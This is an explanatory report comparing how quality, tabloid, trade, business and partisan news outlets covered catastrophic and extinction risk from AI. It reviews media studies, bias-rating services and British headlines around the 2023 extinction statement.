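# How elite, tabloid, trade, business and partisan news outlets differ in covering catastrophic AI risk

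## Types of news outlet and how their coverage is compared

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Extinction and permanent loss of control are also called existential risks. News outlets differ in how much they report this possibility, how dark their wording is, and what kind of problem they present it as. It is less clear whether coverage differs by political leaning, and in particular whether the coverage of right- and left-leaning outlets diverged after 2023. Few studies have counted extinction stories by type of outlet. Most studies measure coverage of AI in general or of any kind of AI risk, from biased algorithms to deepfakes.

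Three events serve as landmarks. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, issued the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

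The May statement was only about extinction, whereas the pause letter listed loss of control over civilisation alongside propaganda and the automation of jobs. An accurate story about the letter could therefore leave out extinction, and a study that counts every such story as extinction coverage will count too many.

### Five types of outlet

Quality newspapers, such as The Guardian, The Times and The New York Times, are general newspapers aimed at educated and influential readers. The British also call them broadsheets because they were once printed on large pages, though The Times now uses small ones. Tabloids are mass-market newspapers or sites with short, dramatic stories and headlines. The Sun is the clearest British example. The Daily Mail usually counts as a tabloid too, though some writers on the press put it in a "middle market" between The Sun and The Times.

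Technology trade outlets, such as Wired and TechCrunch, mainly cover technology. Business outlets, such as Forbes, Fortune and CNBC, mainly cover companies and markets. Partisan outlets are those that a rating service places clearly on the political left or right.

Partisan outlets are defined by their politics and the other types by their readership or subject, so many outlets belong to two types. The Daily Mail is a right-leaning tabloid, and Fox Business is a right-leaning business channel and website. Tabloids can also lean left, and Media Bias/Fact Check's *Daily Mirror* (2016) entry, updated in November 2026, puts that paper left of centre. Quality newspapers vary in their politics too, and AllSides' *The Telegraph* page rates that paper Lean Right, with low confidence. Business titles also range from left to right. In AllSides' *Rating the Bias of Morning Brew, CNBC, Wall Street Journal,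 Business Insider* (2025), a survey of five business titles, respondents placed the newsletter Morning Brew on the moderate left. In the US sample in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), business titles supply most of the moderate-right articles and some of the moderate-left ones.

The overlap makes simple comparisons unreliable. The Daily Mail and The Guardian differ in both type and politics, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains a lurid headline about killer machines. Six reviewers from the left, centre and right ran into this problem when they assessed the Mail in September 2025. According to AllSides' *Daily Mail* entry, all six agreed that sensationalism was the paper's defining bias, but those on the right thought it was mostly a matter of style, while those on the left thought it more often served the right. A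 better comparison would also include a left-leaning tabloid such as the Mirror and a right-leaning quality paper such as The Telegraph.

### Volume, share, tone and frame

Volume is the number of stories an outlet publishes on a subject. It depends heavily on the outlet's size, so researchers often prefer the share, which is the number of stories on the subject divided by a stated total, such as all of the outlet's AI stories. One outlet can have a higher volume than another but a lower share. The figures below are invented.

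| Invented example, one year | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| AI stories | 3,000 | 400 |
| Extinction stories | 60 | 20 |
| Extinction share of AI stories | 2% | 5% |

One outlet can publish three times as many extinction stories as another and still give extinction a smaller share of its AI coverage. Estimating how many warnings reached the public requires the number of stories and the size of the audience, but the share is a better guide to what the editors thought important about AI.

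Percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing the total they are based on. Allaham and colleagues gathered 31,252 articles about AI and calculated their percentages from the 12,385 that reported at least one harm. A risk that appears in 20% of those articles appears in only about 8% of the full set, a large difference when comparing their figures with those from a study that uses all AI news as the total.

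Tone is how positive or negative the wording of a story is. Researchers usually score it by counting words. Words such as "threat" and "destroy" lower the score, and words such as "benefit" and "breakthrough" raise it. This method takes little effort and is consistent, but it doesn't account for who is speaking or why. A column that mocks the idea of AI destroying humanity has to mention that idea, so it may score as negative as a column that takes it seriously.

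A story's frame is its angle on what kind of problem something is, who caused it and what should be done. A story can present extinction from AI as a scientific warning, a failure of regulation, a marketing ploy by AI companies or a reason to beat China. Two stories with identical tone scores can have completely different frames.

So a difference in one measure does not imply a difference in another. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors. The review found that the volume of AI reporting had risen strongly and that the coverage was largely positive and framed in economic terms. This contradicts a complaint that Nielsen says computer scientists make in private, that coverage is relentlessly negative and full of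 killer robots. But the review covers AI news in general, most of it from before ChatGPT, and does not show whether the much smaller body of stories about extinction followed the same pattern.

In the US sample too, right-rated and left-rated outlets often covered the same risk but framed it differently. Misuse of AI by malicious actors appeared in 43.1% of the harm articles from right-rated outlets and 36.2% of those from left-rated ones, the two highest figures of any group. Allaham and colleagues found that each side presented the other as the malicious actor, with right-rated outlets writing about officials who would "make AI woke" and left-rated outlets about AI that could "push far-right agenda on social media".

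### How AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check rate outlets

Researchers who compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets usually take lean ratings from a rating service rather than judge each outlet's politics themselves. A lean rating places an outlet as a whole on a scale from left to right. Two American services, AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, are common sources, and they use different methods.

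AllSides tries to reflect how Americans on average see an outlet. It uses five labels (Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right, Right) and a scale from −6 to +6. Scores within one point of zero are Center, and scores of 3 or more in either direction are Left or Right. In an editorial review, six to nine reviewers with differing politics examine headlines, articles and photographs from up to six months back, and each gives a score. In a blind survey, members of the public rate articles with the branding removed. AllSides also states its confidence in each rating, which is higher when several methods agree. Readers can vote on the ratings, but AllSides uses the votes only to identify ratings that may need a closer look. In February 2026, it added a version of the editorial review in which reviewers score the material separately instead of discussing it (AllSides, 2026).

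According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, one of the site's reviewers reads at least ten headlines and five full stories from an outlet, then scores it from −10 to +10 on four measures. The economic system the outlet favours and its social values each count for 35% of the total, while balance in news reporting and bias in opinion pieces each count for 15%. In the site's example, an outlet that scores −2.5 for economics, −7.5 for social values, −5 for news balance and 0 for opinion gets a total of about −4.3, which is rated Left-Center.

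Because of how the four parts are weighted, an outlet with perfectly balanced news reporting would still be rated Right if it scored +7.5 on the other three parts. None of the parts is about technology, so the score doesn't directly measure how an outlet treats AI.

*Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) points out that the seven-level scale Media Bias/Fact Check describes on its site does not match the five-point scale in the data it supplies. The critique also notes that the site's separate credibility score includes the bias rating. Under the published rules, an outlet rated Least Biased earns three credibility points for that rating, while one rated Left or Right earns one. A researcher who drops low-credibility outlets to clean up a sample will therefore tend to drop partisan ones, which may be the outlets the study is about.

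The services also disagree with each other. AllSides rates the Daily Mail 1.48 and Fox Business 2.74, both Lean Right, though Fox Business is close to the border with Right. Media Bias/Fact Check reverses the order, rating the Mail 6.4 (Right) and Fox Business 4.0 (Right-Center). Ad Fontes Media's *Daily Mail Bias and Reliability* rates the Mail 4.60 on a scale that runs to 42 in each direction, and labels it "Middle". Whether a study of right-leaning coverage includes the Mail could therefore depend on which service's ratings it uses.

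Raters disagree partly because they rate different things. Media Bias/Fact Check takes Fox Business's television hosts into account. According to its *Media Bias* page, AllSides normally rates only written online material, and in some cases rates news and opinion separately. Its *Fox News Digital* rating covers the website and not the cable channel, so it may not hold for the channel's evening talk shows. Both services' ratings are also harder to apply to British papers, because AllSides measures American perceptions and Media Bias/Fact Check describes its scale as primarily tailored to US politics.

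Neither label measures an outlet's quality. The American journalism institute Poynter (2021) noted that AllSides does not explicitly rate editorial standards, so an outlet labelled Center is not necessarily a quality newspaper.

### What a lean rating cannot say about a single story

An outlet's bias rating is a kind of average, and its individual stories can vary widely. When AllSides reviewers examined Fox Business in July 2022, they found some slanted stories about President Biden's economic policy and many others they judged to be Center. AllSides also warns that a Center outlet may run articles that display bias. Ad Fontes Media, which scores articles one by one, found wide variation at the Daily Mail. Its piece *Why is Daily Mail where it is on the Media Bias Chart?* suggests that critics remember the worst examples and expect the whole paper to match them.

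*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025), a study of software that sorts texts by their politics, accepts an outlet's political label as a stand-in for the label of each article it publishes. It cites a 2020 measurement by Baly and colleagues in which the two differed in only 3.11% of cases. If that rate holds widely, this substitution is safe enough for political news. It is harder to apply to coverage of extinction from AI, because nobody can assume in advance that fear of AI belongs to the left or the right. Researchers can still use the labels to group outlets and count what each group published. But they cannot conclude that a particular warning in a right-rated outlet is a right-wing warning, since the story may be wire copy or an interview with a scientist who has no party affiliation.

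Research on readers gives another reason for caution. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025), a study of news on Twitter, says that people on opposing political sides may share different articles from the same outlet on the same topic. It cites US work that found significantly more political segregation between stories than between outlets.

### What would count as divergence after 2023

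Left- and right-leaning outlets diverged after 2023 if the gap between their coverage grew. Showing this requires data from before and after. If right-rated outlets gave extinction twice the share of coverage that left-rated outlets did in 2024, they may have done the same in 2022. Allaham and colleagues pooled articles from January 2022 to October 2024 into one sample, so their comparison can show a gap but not whether it grew. A rise in coverage on both sides does not by itself show divergence, since ChatGPT and the statements of 2023 gave every newsroom more to report.

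The test needs the same measure, the same total and the same outlets in both periods. Keeping the outlets in each group the same takes care because their ratings change. AllSides rated Fox News Lean Right from 2017 and later moved it to Right, after noticing more sensationalism on its homepage in the months after January 2021. In September 2025, it moved the Daily Mail from Right to Lean Right. If researchers regroup outlets each year by their latest rating, the gap between the groups can widen even if no outlet changes its AI coverage.

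How the gap is measured also matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that extinction rose from 1% to 3% of AI stories on the left and from 2% to 6% on the right. The gap tripled from one percentage point to three, but the right's share was double the left's in both years, so this would be weak evidence of divergence. A rise from 2% to 3% on the left and from 2% to 6% on the right would be much stronger evidence, since the two sides started level. The same test applies separately to tone and to frame, and outlets could diverge on one of these while their volumes of coverage changed at similar rates.

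## Political and business differences before ChatGPT, 2018 to 2022

Whether left- and right-leaning outlets diverged after 2023 depends partly on how far apart they already were. Before ChatGPT, researchers found that the two sides stressed different things about AI and that left-leaning outlets used more negative language. Technology publications were slightly more positive than general newspapers. These studies covered AI news in general and were not designed to measure coverage of extinction, though readers have sometimes taken one of them as evidence that liberal media fear AI more.

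### Industry news and political emphasis in Britain

In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford analysed 760 articles about AI from eight months of reporting by six mainstream British outlets. *An Industry-Led Debate*, the resulting factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen, published that December, reported that nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation, according to the accompanying press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Outlets also regularly covered start-ups, buyouts, investments and promotional events.

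Industry also supplied many of the sources. The press release says that 33% of articles were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, whereas Nielsen gives 33% as industry's share of all individual sources. These measures differ because an article that quotes one executive and three professors could count as based on industry sources, even though only a quarter of its sources come from industry. Nielsen's version is more likely, because the release goes on to say that industry had nearly twice as many sources as academia and six times as many as government.

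Reporters who cover a product launch and quote the company's chief executive have little reason to bring up human extinction. But after company heads signed the extinction statement in May 2023, quoting them could put extinction into the news.

According to the release, about 12% of the articles, or roughly 90, referred to Elon Musk, who had warned for years that AI could endanger humanity. These mentions don't reliably indicate coverage of extinction risk, because Musk also ran Tesla and SpaceX, and a story about self-driving cars could mention him without discussing that warning.

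Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics, including discrimination, privacy and algorithmic bias (software treating some groups of people unfairly). Brennen and Nielsen concluded that AI was becoming politicised through the choice of topics. The press release includes no percentages for this split. The sample had only six outlets, so one newsroom's habits could have shaped the result for its side.

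These are differences in framing, and neither list includes extinction. The danger is usually that a rival country gets ahead, in stories about geopolitics, or that a system misjudges a job applicant or a suspect, in stories about discrimination. Neither danger requires a machine to escape human control.

*What to expect when you're expecting robots* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2022), by the same team, examined how British news outlets imagined AI's future. It used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of the assumptions built into a text, and found that outlets shaped expectations through the sources they chose and the comparisons they offered. Together these created the impression of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any ...". Artificial general intelligence normally means a single system that can match people at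 most kinds of mental work. In the pseudo version, one program might read medical scans and another might steer a car, but a reader who meets both under the name "AI" could easily imagine one very capable system.

This bears on catastrophic risk because arguments about extinction also begin with a very capable AI, then add that it might pursue aims its makers did not intend. The Oxford team described an expectation of great capability without that danger. Journalists presented AI as an answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery and rarely asked whether it was the best answer. The finding is about British news as a whole, so it does not show whether tabloids and quality newspapers differed in this respect.

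Canadian outlets, like British ones, treated AI as a business story. A report cited by Nielsen found that they covered it more as business news than as science and technology, and that established media in Canada carried very few critical voices.

### Business and technology titles

Evidence from before ChatGPT gives only modest support to the idea that business and technology outlets covered AI most favourably, as they might have if much AI news was business news.

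The widest survey of newspaper types is Vergeer's (2020) *Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press*, which studied articles about AI from all Dutch newspapers between 2000 and 2018. Coverage grew from 2014 onward, and several types of newspaper covered many of the topics differently. Robots that play football appeared throughout the period, while technology giants and fake news became more prominent in later articles. Positive and negative sentiment stayed balanced across the press as a whole, but this could be the combined result of a favourable business press and a more critical general press.

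The most striking difference Vergeer found between types of newspaper was that religious ones published less about AI, even though AI topics such as consciousness and the singularity have religious overtones. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control, so it is closely related to existential risk. An outlet's readership can evidently affect how much it writes about AI, regardless of its politics.

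*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compares technology outlets with general newspapers more directly. It analyses 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 by two general newspapers, The New York Times and The Guardian, and two technology outlets, Wired and Gizmodo. The software used in the study started from a list of positive and negative words, worked out how closely other words were related to them, and gave each article a score, with higher scores being more positive.

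| Outlet | Type | Average sentiment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | Technology | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Wired | Technology | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| The Guardian | General newspaper | −0.02 | 1.01 |
| The New York Times | General newspaper | −0.15 | 0.85 |

Both technology outlets scored higher in sentiment than both newspapers. The differences among the four were statistically significant but small. The standard deviation, which measures how much an outlet's own articles vary, was several times larger than most of the gaps between outlets. Based on the test statistic that Nguyen and Hekman report, differences between the four outlets account for only about 3.5% of the variation in sentiment.

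The outlets also do not fall into two neat groups. The Guardian was closer to Wired, which was 0.10 above it, than to the other newspaper, The New York Times, which was 0.13 below it. Gizmodo was 0.24 above Wired.

Politics may explain part of the gap. Nguyen and Hekman point out that both newspapers are considered left-leaning, which might make them more critical of technology companies, and that centre-right newspapers could have framed AI differently. The outlets also shared writers. Cade Metz, one of the most prolific AI reporters in the sample, wrote for both Wired and The New York Times, so some of the contrast between the two is between articles by the same reporter.

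The study also searched for four kinds of risk: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and disinformation. About 55% of the articles mentioned at least one, most commonly biased data. Stories about technical advances and basic research mentioned these risks less often than stories about AI in practical use. A technology outlet could therefore seem less concerned about risk only because it publishes more stories about research. Extinction was not among the four risks, so a low count could not show that an outlet ignored it.

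More recent work supports the idea that subject matter and sources affect tone. *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026) found that trade media were more positive about AI, while national media offered a broader mix. Coverage was most positive in articles about the economy, operations, strategy and technology, and more critical in those about regulation and employees. An outlet that writes mainly about strategy may therefore sound enthusiastic even if a newspaper would be just as positive on the same subject. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) found generally cautious coverage in three leading US dailies, but a more positive tone when developers or vendors were the only ones discussing their tools.

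### The more negative tone of liberal-leaning outlets

*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023), by three marketing researchers at Virginia Tech, is the best-known comparison of partisan coverage from this period. It compares 7,840 articles from US and British outlets. The paper came out after ChatGPT, but the articles date from 25 May 2019 to 25 May 2021. Each article had to contain "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm". The second term is broad enough that a story about how a social network orders its posts could qualify.

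The study sorted the outlets by their AllSides ratings. The liberal-leaning group included The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Guardian, and the conservative-leaning group included The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and the Daily Mail.

They then scored each article with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that compares the words in a text with prepared lists. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI may have everything to do with political ideology* explains that the tone score starts from the percentage of positive emotion words minus the percentage of negative ones. For example, a 500-word article with 20 positive words and 10 negative ones would get 4% minus 2%, or two percentage points. The program converts that difference to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores are more positive.

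Liberal-leaning outlets had the more negative tone. *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence than conservative media, study finds* (Dolan, 2023), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that the gap remained when the researchers controlled for two other scores based on word choice, which measured how analytical and how authentic the writing was. The analysis also accounted for publication date. Neither the university's announcement nor the PsyPost article says how large the gap was, which matters because even a slight difference in average tone can be statistically reliable in a sample of nearly 8,000 articles.

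The three liberal-leaning titles named above are all quality newspapers, while the conservative-leaning ones are a business daily and two tabloids, so the two groups differ in more than politics. If business news about AI tends to be upbeat, The Wall Street Journal could have raised the conservative average for reasons unrelated to conservatism. The tabloids might have lowered it because they favor dramatic stories. Each title's effect depends on how many of the articles it supplied. Controlling for writing style does not remove this problem, because two articles can be equally analytical and still cover different subjects.

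### How concern about social bias explained the gap

Yi and colleagues then examined why the tone differed. They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between an outlet's political leaning and its tone could be explained by concern that AI would magnify social biases, such as those involving race, gender or income.

The method has two main steps. The first estimates how much more concern about bias liberal-leaning outlets express. The second estimates how much tone falls as that concern rises, among outlets of the same leaning. Multiplying the two results gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the tone gap that runs through concern about bias. In the simplest case, with *a* for the first result, *b* for the second and *c′* for whatever gap remains, the total gap is:

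*c = c′ + (a × b)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that liberal-leaning outlets score 2 points higher on concern about bias, and that each extra point goes with a tone score 1.5 points lower. The indirect effect is then 3 points. If the total gap in tone is 4 points, concern about bias accounts for three quarters of it and leaves 1 point unexplained.

In the study, concern about social bias helped to explain the gap, while concerns about privacy and unemployment did not. In the Oxford findings, privacy was one of the subjects that left-leaning British outlets had stressed in 2018. But a side can write more about a subject without that subject making its overall tone darker. It's also possible that by 2019 both sides were equally worried about privacy, or that the different mix of countries and outlets changed the pattern.

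Mediation analysis cannot prove cause and effect on its own. Some third factor, such as the number of stories an outlet ran about policing, could increase both concern about bias and negative language. A more basic problem is that both measures come from the text of the same articles. Even a neutral description of racist software will probably need negative words such as "unfair" and "harm". Liberal-leaning outlets may therefore have disliked AI more because of its biases, or they may only have run more stories about bias, which tend to use negative words whatever the reporter thinks of AI.

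The researchers also compared the tone of articles about AI in the year before and the year after a police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020. The tone became more negative after his death. They argue that his death made the media more sensitive to social bias in general, and therefore more critical of a technology already known for biased results.

The explanation is plausible and agrees with the mediation analysis. But the second year also included much of the Covid-19 pandemic and a bitter US presidential election, either of which could have made news writing more negative on many subjects. Ruling that out would require comparing the AI coverage with articles on other subjects from the same two years. The finding is not evidence of growing political division, since in Dolan's account the change influenced AI coverage across the political spectrum.

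### Did liberal outlets fear AI more?

The study does not strongly support the claim that liberal media fear AI more, or the claim that they were more willing to treat it as a threat to humanity. Both are easy to infer from how the study was publicised. Virginia Tech's announcement summarised it by saying that liberal-leaning media tend to be "more opposed to AI", and PsyPost's headline used the phrase "higher aversion".

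A negative tone score is weak evidence of opposition to AI, because the program counts emotional words in the whole article, including those that have nothing to do with AI. A report on a violent arrest that mentions facial recognition in its last paragraph will score as negative, even if the reporter has no objection to the software. Some of this noise should cancel out across thousands of articles, but not if one side publishes more such stories.

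It is a further stretch to read the gap as fear of extinction, because the concern that explained it was about social bias. A newspaper can object to software that rejects women's job applications and still regard human extinction as science fiction. The two concerns sometimes compete. Nielsen describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of what she calls the "AI panic", who writes about journalism that emphasizes extinction and draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination. An editor who shares that view might respond to growing interest in bias by running fewer stories about extinction. Greater concern on the left about bias could therefore accompany either more or less coverage of extinction, and the tone scores cannot be used to tell which.

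The dates weaken the inference further. The last article in the sample appeared 18 months before ChatGPT's release and two years before the extinction statement, so the outlets had not yet had to decide how to report a warning signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. The idea that AI might destroy humanity was already familiar, and some of the 7,840 articles may have discussed it. But the main explanations Yi and colleagues tested were social bias, privacy and unemployment, so their tests would not have shown whether the outlets differed over extinction.

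The study is more useful as a baseline for judging later differences in tone, and the British findings of 2018 can serve as a baseline for frames. At least one later test of tone covers the years before and after ChatGPT. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) found a small overall decline in the tone of US coverage, and the decline did not differ by political leaning.

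## British tabloids and quality newspapers in 2023

Research on the British press in the first half of 2023 gives only limited support to the idea that tabloids spread stories about AI wiping out humanity while quality newspapers stayed calm. The Daily Star had the highest proportion of alarming headlines about AI, but The Times was close behind. In the one available count of articles on existential risk by newspaper, quality papers published more than twice as many as tabloids. Researchers collected the figures behind both comparisons for other purposes.

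### Warnings of danger in headlines

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI that British news outlets published between 1 January and 30 May 2023. They searched the Lexis news database for terms such as "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Bard" (then the name of Google's chatbot) and kept only articles with one of the terms in the headline. Six outlets had at least 20 headlines each. The researchers grouped the rest as "Other", which included both The Sun and regional papers.

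They then read the headlines and sorted them by theme. The largest theme, "impending danger", covered warnings of future harm and had 248 headlines (37%). Explanations of what AI is or what a new product does made up 26%, headlines about benefits 13%, and those about failures or misuse 11%. The rest were mostly jokes, journalists' experiments with chatbots, and headlines that fitted no theme. The total number of headlines per month rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

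"Impending danger" covers much more than extinction. Roe and Perkins give as examples both an Independent headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" and the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". They did not count extinction headlines separately. They also stopped collecting headlines on the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction risk, so the next day's newspapers are not in the sample.

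| Title | Type | AI headlines | "Impending danger" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Star | Tabloid | 42 | 21 | 50% |
| The Times | Quality | 109 | 51 | 47% |
| Other | Mixed | 92 | 37 | 40% |
| The Telegraph | Quality | 132 | 45 | 34% |
| The Independent | Quality | 166 | 54 | 33% |
| The Guardian | Quality | 97 | 31 | 32% |
| Daily Mail | Tabloid | 33 | 9 | 27% |

The shares in the table are based on the counts by theme. Roe and Perkins give 29% for the Mail, apparently because their monthly count has 31 Mail headlines instead of 33.

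The researchers grouped the papers by politics, not by type, but their counts allow a rough comparison. The two tabloids had 30 danger headlines out of 75, or 40%, while the four quality newspapers had 181 out of 504, or 36%. If the researchers had put three of the tabloids' danger headlines under a different theme, the difference would have disappeared. The gaps within each type were much wider. The two tabloids, the Star and the Mail, are at opposite ends of the table, 23 percentage points apart, and The Times and The Guardian are 15 points apart.

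The high figure for The Times is uncertain because some of the paper's headlines may have been put under the wrong theme. Roe and Perkins count no Times headlines about failures or misuse, yet one of their examples of that theme is a Times headline about a chatbot failing a French philosophy exam. Even so, the figures give no sign that quality newspapers as a group avoided alarming headlines. Roe and Perkins give competition for online readers as one reason for sensational headlines, and both types of paper face that competition.

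### No clear political split in the headlines

Roe and Perkins also looked for the political split that Brennen, Howard and Nielsen had found in British coverage in 2018, but found little evidence of it. They took each paper's politics from a 2017 YouGov survey, which put The Times, The Telegraph and the Mail on the right, The Guardian on the left, and The Independent and the Star in the centre. Most themes appeared in similar proportions across the political range, and they noticed no difference in how left- and right-leaning papers expressed danger. They accept that a larger sample over a longer period might have revealed a difference.

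The study's counts give only weak support to the slight tendency it describes, in which right-leaning papers published more headlines about danger and more explanations, and The Guardian published more about failures and misuse. Danger accounted for 38% of headlines in the three right-leaning papers combined, against 32% in The Guardian, but the right-leaning share falls to 33% without The Times. Explanations were most common in The Guardian, at 37% of its headlines. Failures and misuse made up 14% of The Guardian's headlines, but 19% of The Independent's and more than 20% of the Mail's.

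The Guardian is the only paper counted as left-leaning, so anything peculiar to its coverage would look like a political difference. If The Independent were also counted as left-leaning, the left's danger share would still be 32%.

These results do not show that the split of 2018 had closed. In 2018 each side stressed different subjects, but Roe and Perkins sorted headlines by the kind of message. A warning about lost jobs and a warning about biased software could both count as "impending danger", so two papers could publish equal numbers of warnings about different dangers.

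### The AI anxiety index

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety" based on the style of newspaper headlines. They use the term for the unease caused by presenting AI as something alien that acts on its own and that nobody understands. They applied the index to 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Britain, the United States, Spain, France and Germany. The headlines date from June 2022 to May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's release.

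The index combines nine features of a headline. The score goes up if AI is the subject of the sentence, if its verb describes something humans do, or if the headline contains words about the future or uncertainty. Pronouns and easy wording also raise it, and names of particular people, places or organisations lower it. For another feature, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check for four ideas: that AI could dehumanise people, escape human control, make people obsolete, or be dangerous in uses such as killing and disinformation.

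An invented headline such as "Will AI take your job?" would score high on several of these features. Its subject is AI, and it is a question about the future addressed to the reader. It also suggests that machines will replace people, and it names nobody. "Leeds hospital tests AI scanner" would score much lower.

Sanguinetti and Palomo combined the features into a single score. They put the features on a common scale, then used principal component analysis, which merges features that tend to rise and fall together into a few combined scores. They kept three of these scores, added them up and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

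The Manchester Evening News had the highest score of the ten papers, followed by The Guardian and The New York Times. The Spanish regional paper La Voz de Galicia had the lowest. After ChatGPT's release, the average score rose by 61% for the regional papers and fell by 7% for the national ones. Part of the regional rise occurred because La Voz had supplied most of the regional headlines before ChatGPT, and its low scores pulled the average down less once the other regional papers began to write about AI.

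The sample includes only two British papers, the Manchester Evening News and The Guardian, so the index cannot show whether national tabloids stand out. The Guardian's score does show that a quality newspaper can use many devices that people associate with tabloids. Sanguinetti and Palomo link that score to the paper's critical opinion pieces and to its worldwide online readership, for which it writes clickable headlines with few local names.

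A headline can score high without being about extinction or being wrong. "AI could wipe out humanity" would probably score high even if the article under it accurately reported what the signatories of the extinction statement feared. The nine features are also only loosely related. Their reliability score was 0.587, where 1 would mean they all measured the same thing, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

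### Headlines on the extinction statement

According to Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023), a round-up of the front pages of 31 May, three national papers led with the extinction statement the morning after its release: The Times, the Daily Mail and the i, a compact quality daily. The other tabloids led with different stories: The Sun with a television presenter's return to work, the Star with a suspected Russian "espionage whale", and the Daily Mirror with a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages. The Guardian, The Telegraph and The Independent also led with the Johnson row.

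The Mail's report, *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'*, by its science editor, Victoria Allen, had the second headline "Threat 'as bad as nuclear war'". The Independent's website headlined its report *AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn*. In the daily edition, the same opening paragraphs appeared under *Humans could be wiped out by robots AI pioneers warn* (2023), which is at least as lurid as the Mail's headline and adds robots, which the statement does not mention. The Mail therefore seems more dramatic than The Independent only when compared with its website.

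The Times, a quality newspaper, ran the headline "AI pioneers fear extinction", according to *Cooking the Books 1*, a column on a socialist website. The column objected to the newspaper's claim that the experts had warned AI could lead to human extinction, because their statement only called for reducing "the risk of extinction" and didn't define that risk. The objection is rather strict, since it makes little sense to call for reducing a risk you don't think exists.

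The comparison with nuclear war came from the Center for AI Safety, which headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This goes a little further than the statement, which ranked the two as priorities without saying that they were equally dangerous. Journalists at both tabloids and quality newspapers could take the most dramatic part of their headlines from the press release.

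Allen's report was also less one-sided than its headline. It ended with two sceptical academics, one of whom, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, said the idea of a superior machine intelligence threatening humanity was unrealistic. Much of the danger Allen described came from people using AI, for example to make chemical weapons or to fake evidence that might tip a conflict into nuclear war.

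The Independent published its doubts in a separate comment piece, *The real reason companies are warning that AI is as bad as nuclear war*, in which Griffin argued that the warning was very convenient for the people who make AI. Griffin questioned the motives of those who gave the warning, whereas the academics in the Mail thought the danger was exaggerated. These examples from three papers on one day illustrate how editors worded the story, but are too few to show how often either type of paper used such language.

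### Who gave the warnings

The people behind these warnings had been in British newspapers for years. Nerlich (2023) traced them through the Nexis newspaper database in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog. On 8 June 2023 she searched for articles containing "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English-language news since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. She does not break down the British total by year or newspaper.

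Nerlich's account is mainly about who spoke about AI risk. Over about 15 years, people who built or sold AI joined the academics who studied its dangers. In 2007 The Daily Telegraph wrote about a television series whose guests included the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The astronomer Martin Rees was prominent from 2012, after he helped set up a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote about intelligent machines for The Independent in 2014, and Musk appeared more and more often from 2015. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined them in 2023, as did the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google and spoke about the risk.

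Nearly every article that Nerlich quotes came from a quality newspaper. She mentions tabloids only once, to say that some called the Cambridge centre the centre for "Terminator studies". This suggests that quality newspapers covered existential risk seriously long before ChatGPT. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Nerlich chose which of the 200 articles to quote and a tabloid reporter might avoid the academic phrase "existential risk". Allen's report in the Mail contains "existential threat" and "risk of extinction" but not "existential risk", so Nerlich's search would have missed it.

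*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, used a wider set of search terms and a close reading of five articles, chosen from 196 published in British newspapers between 30 November 2022 and 30 May 2023. Only one of the five came from a tabloid.

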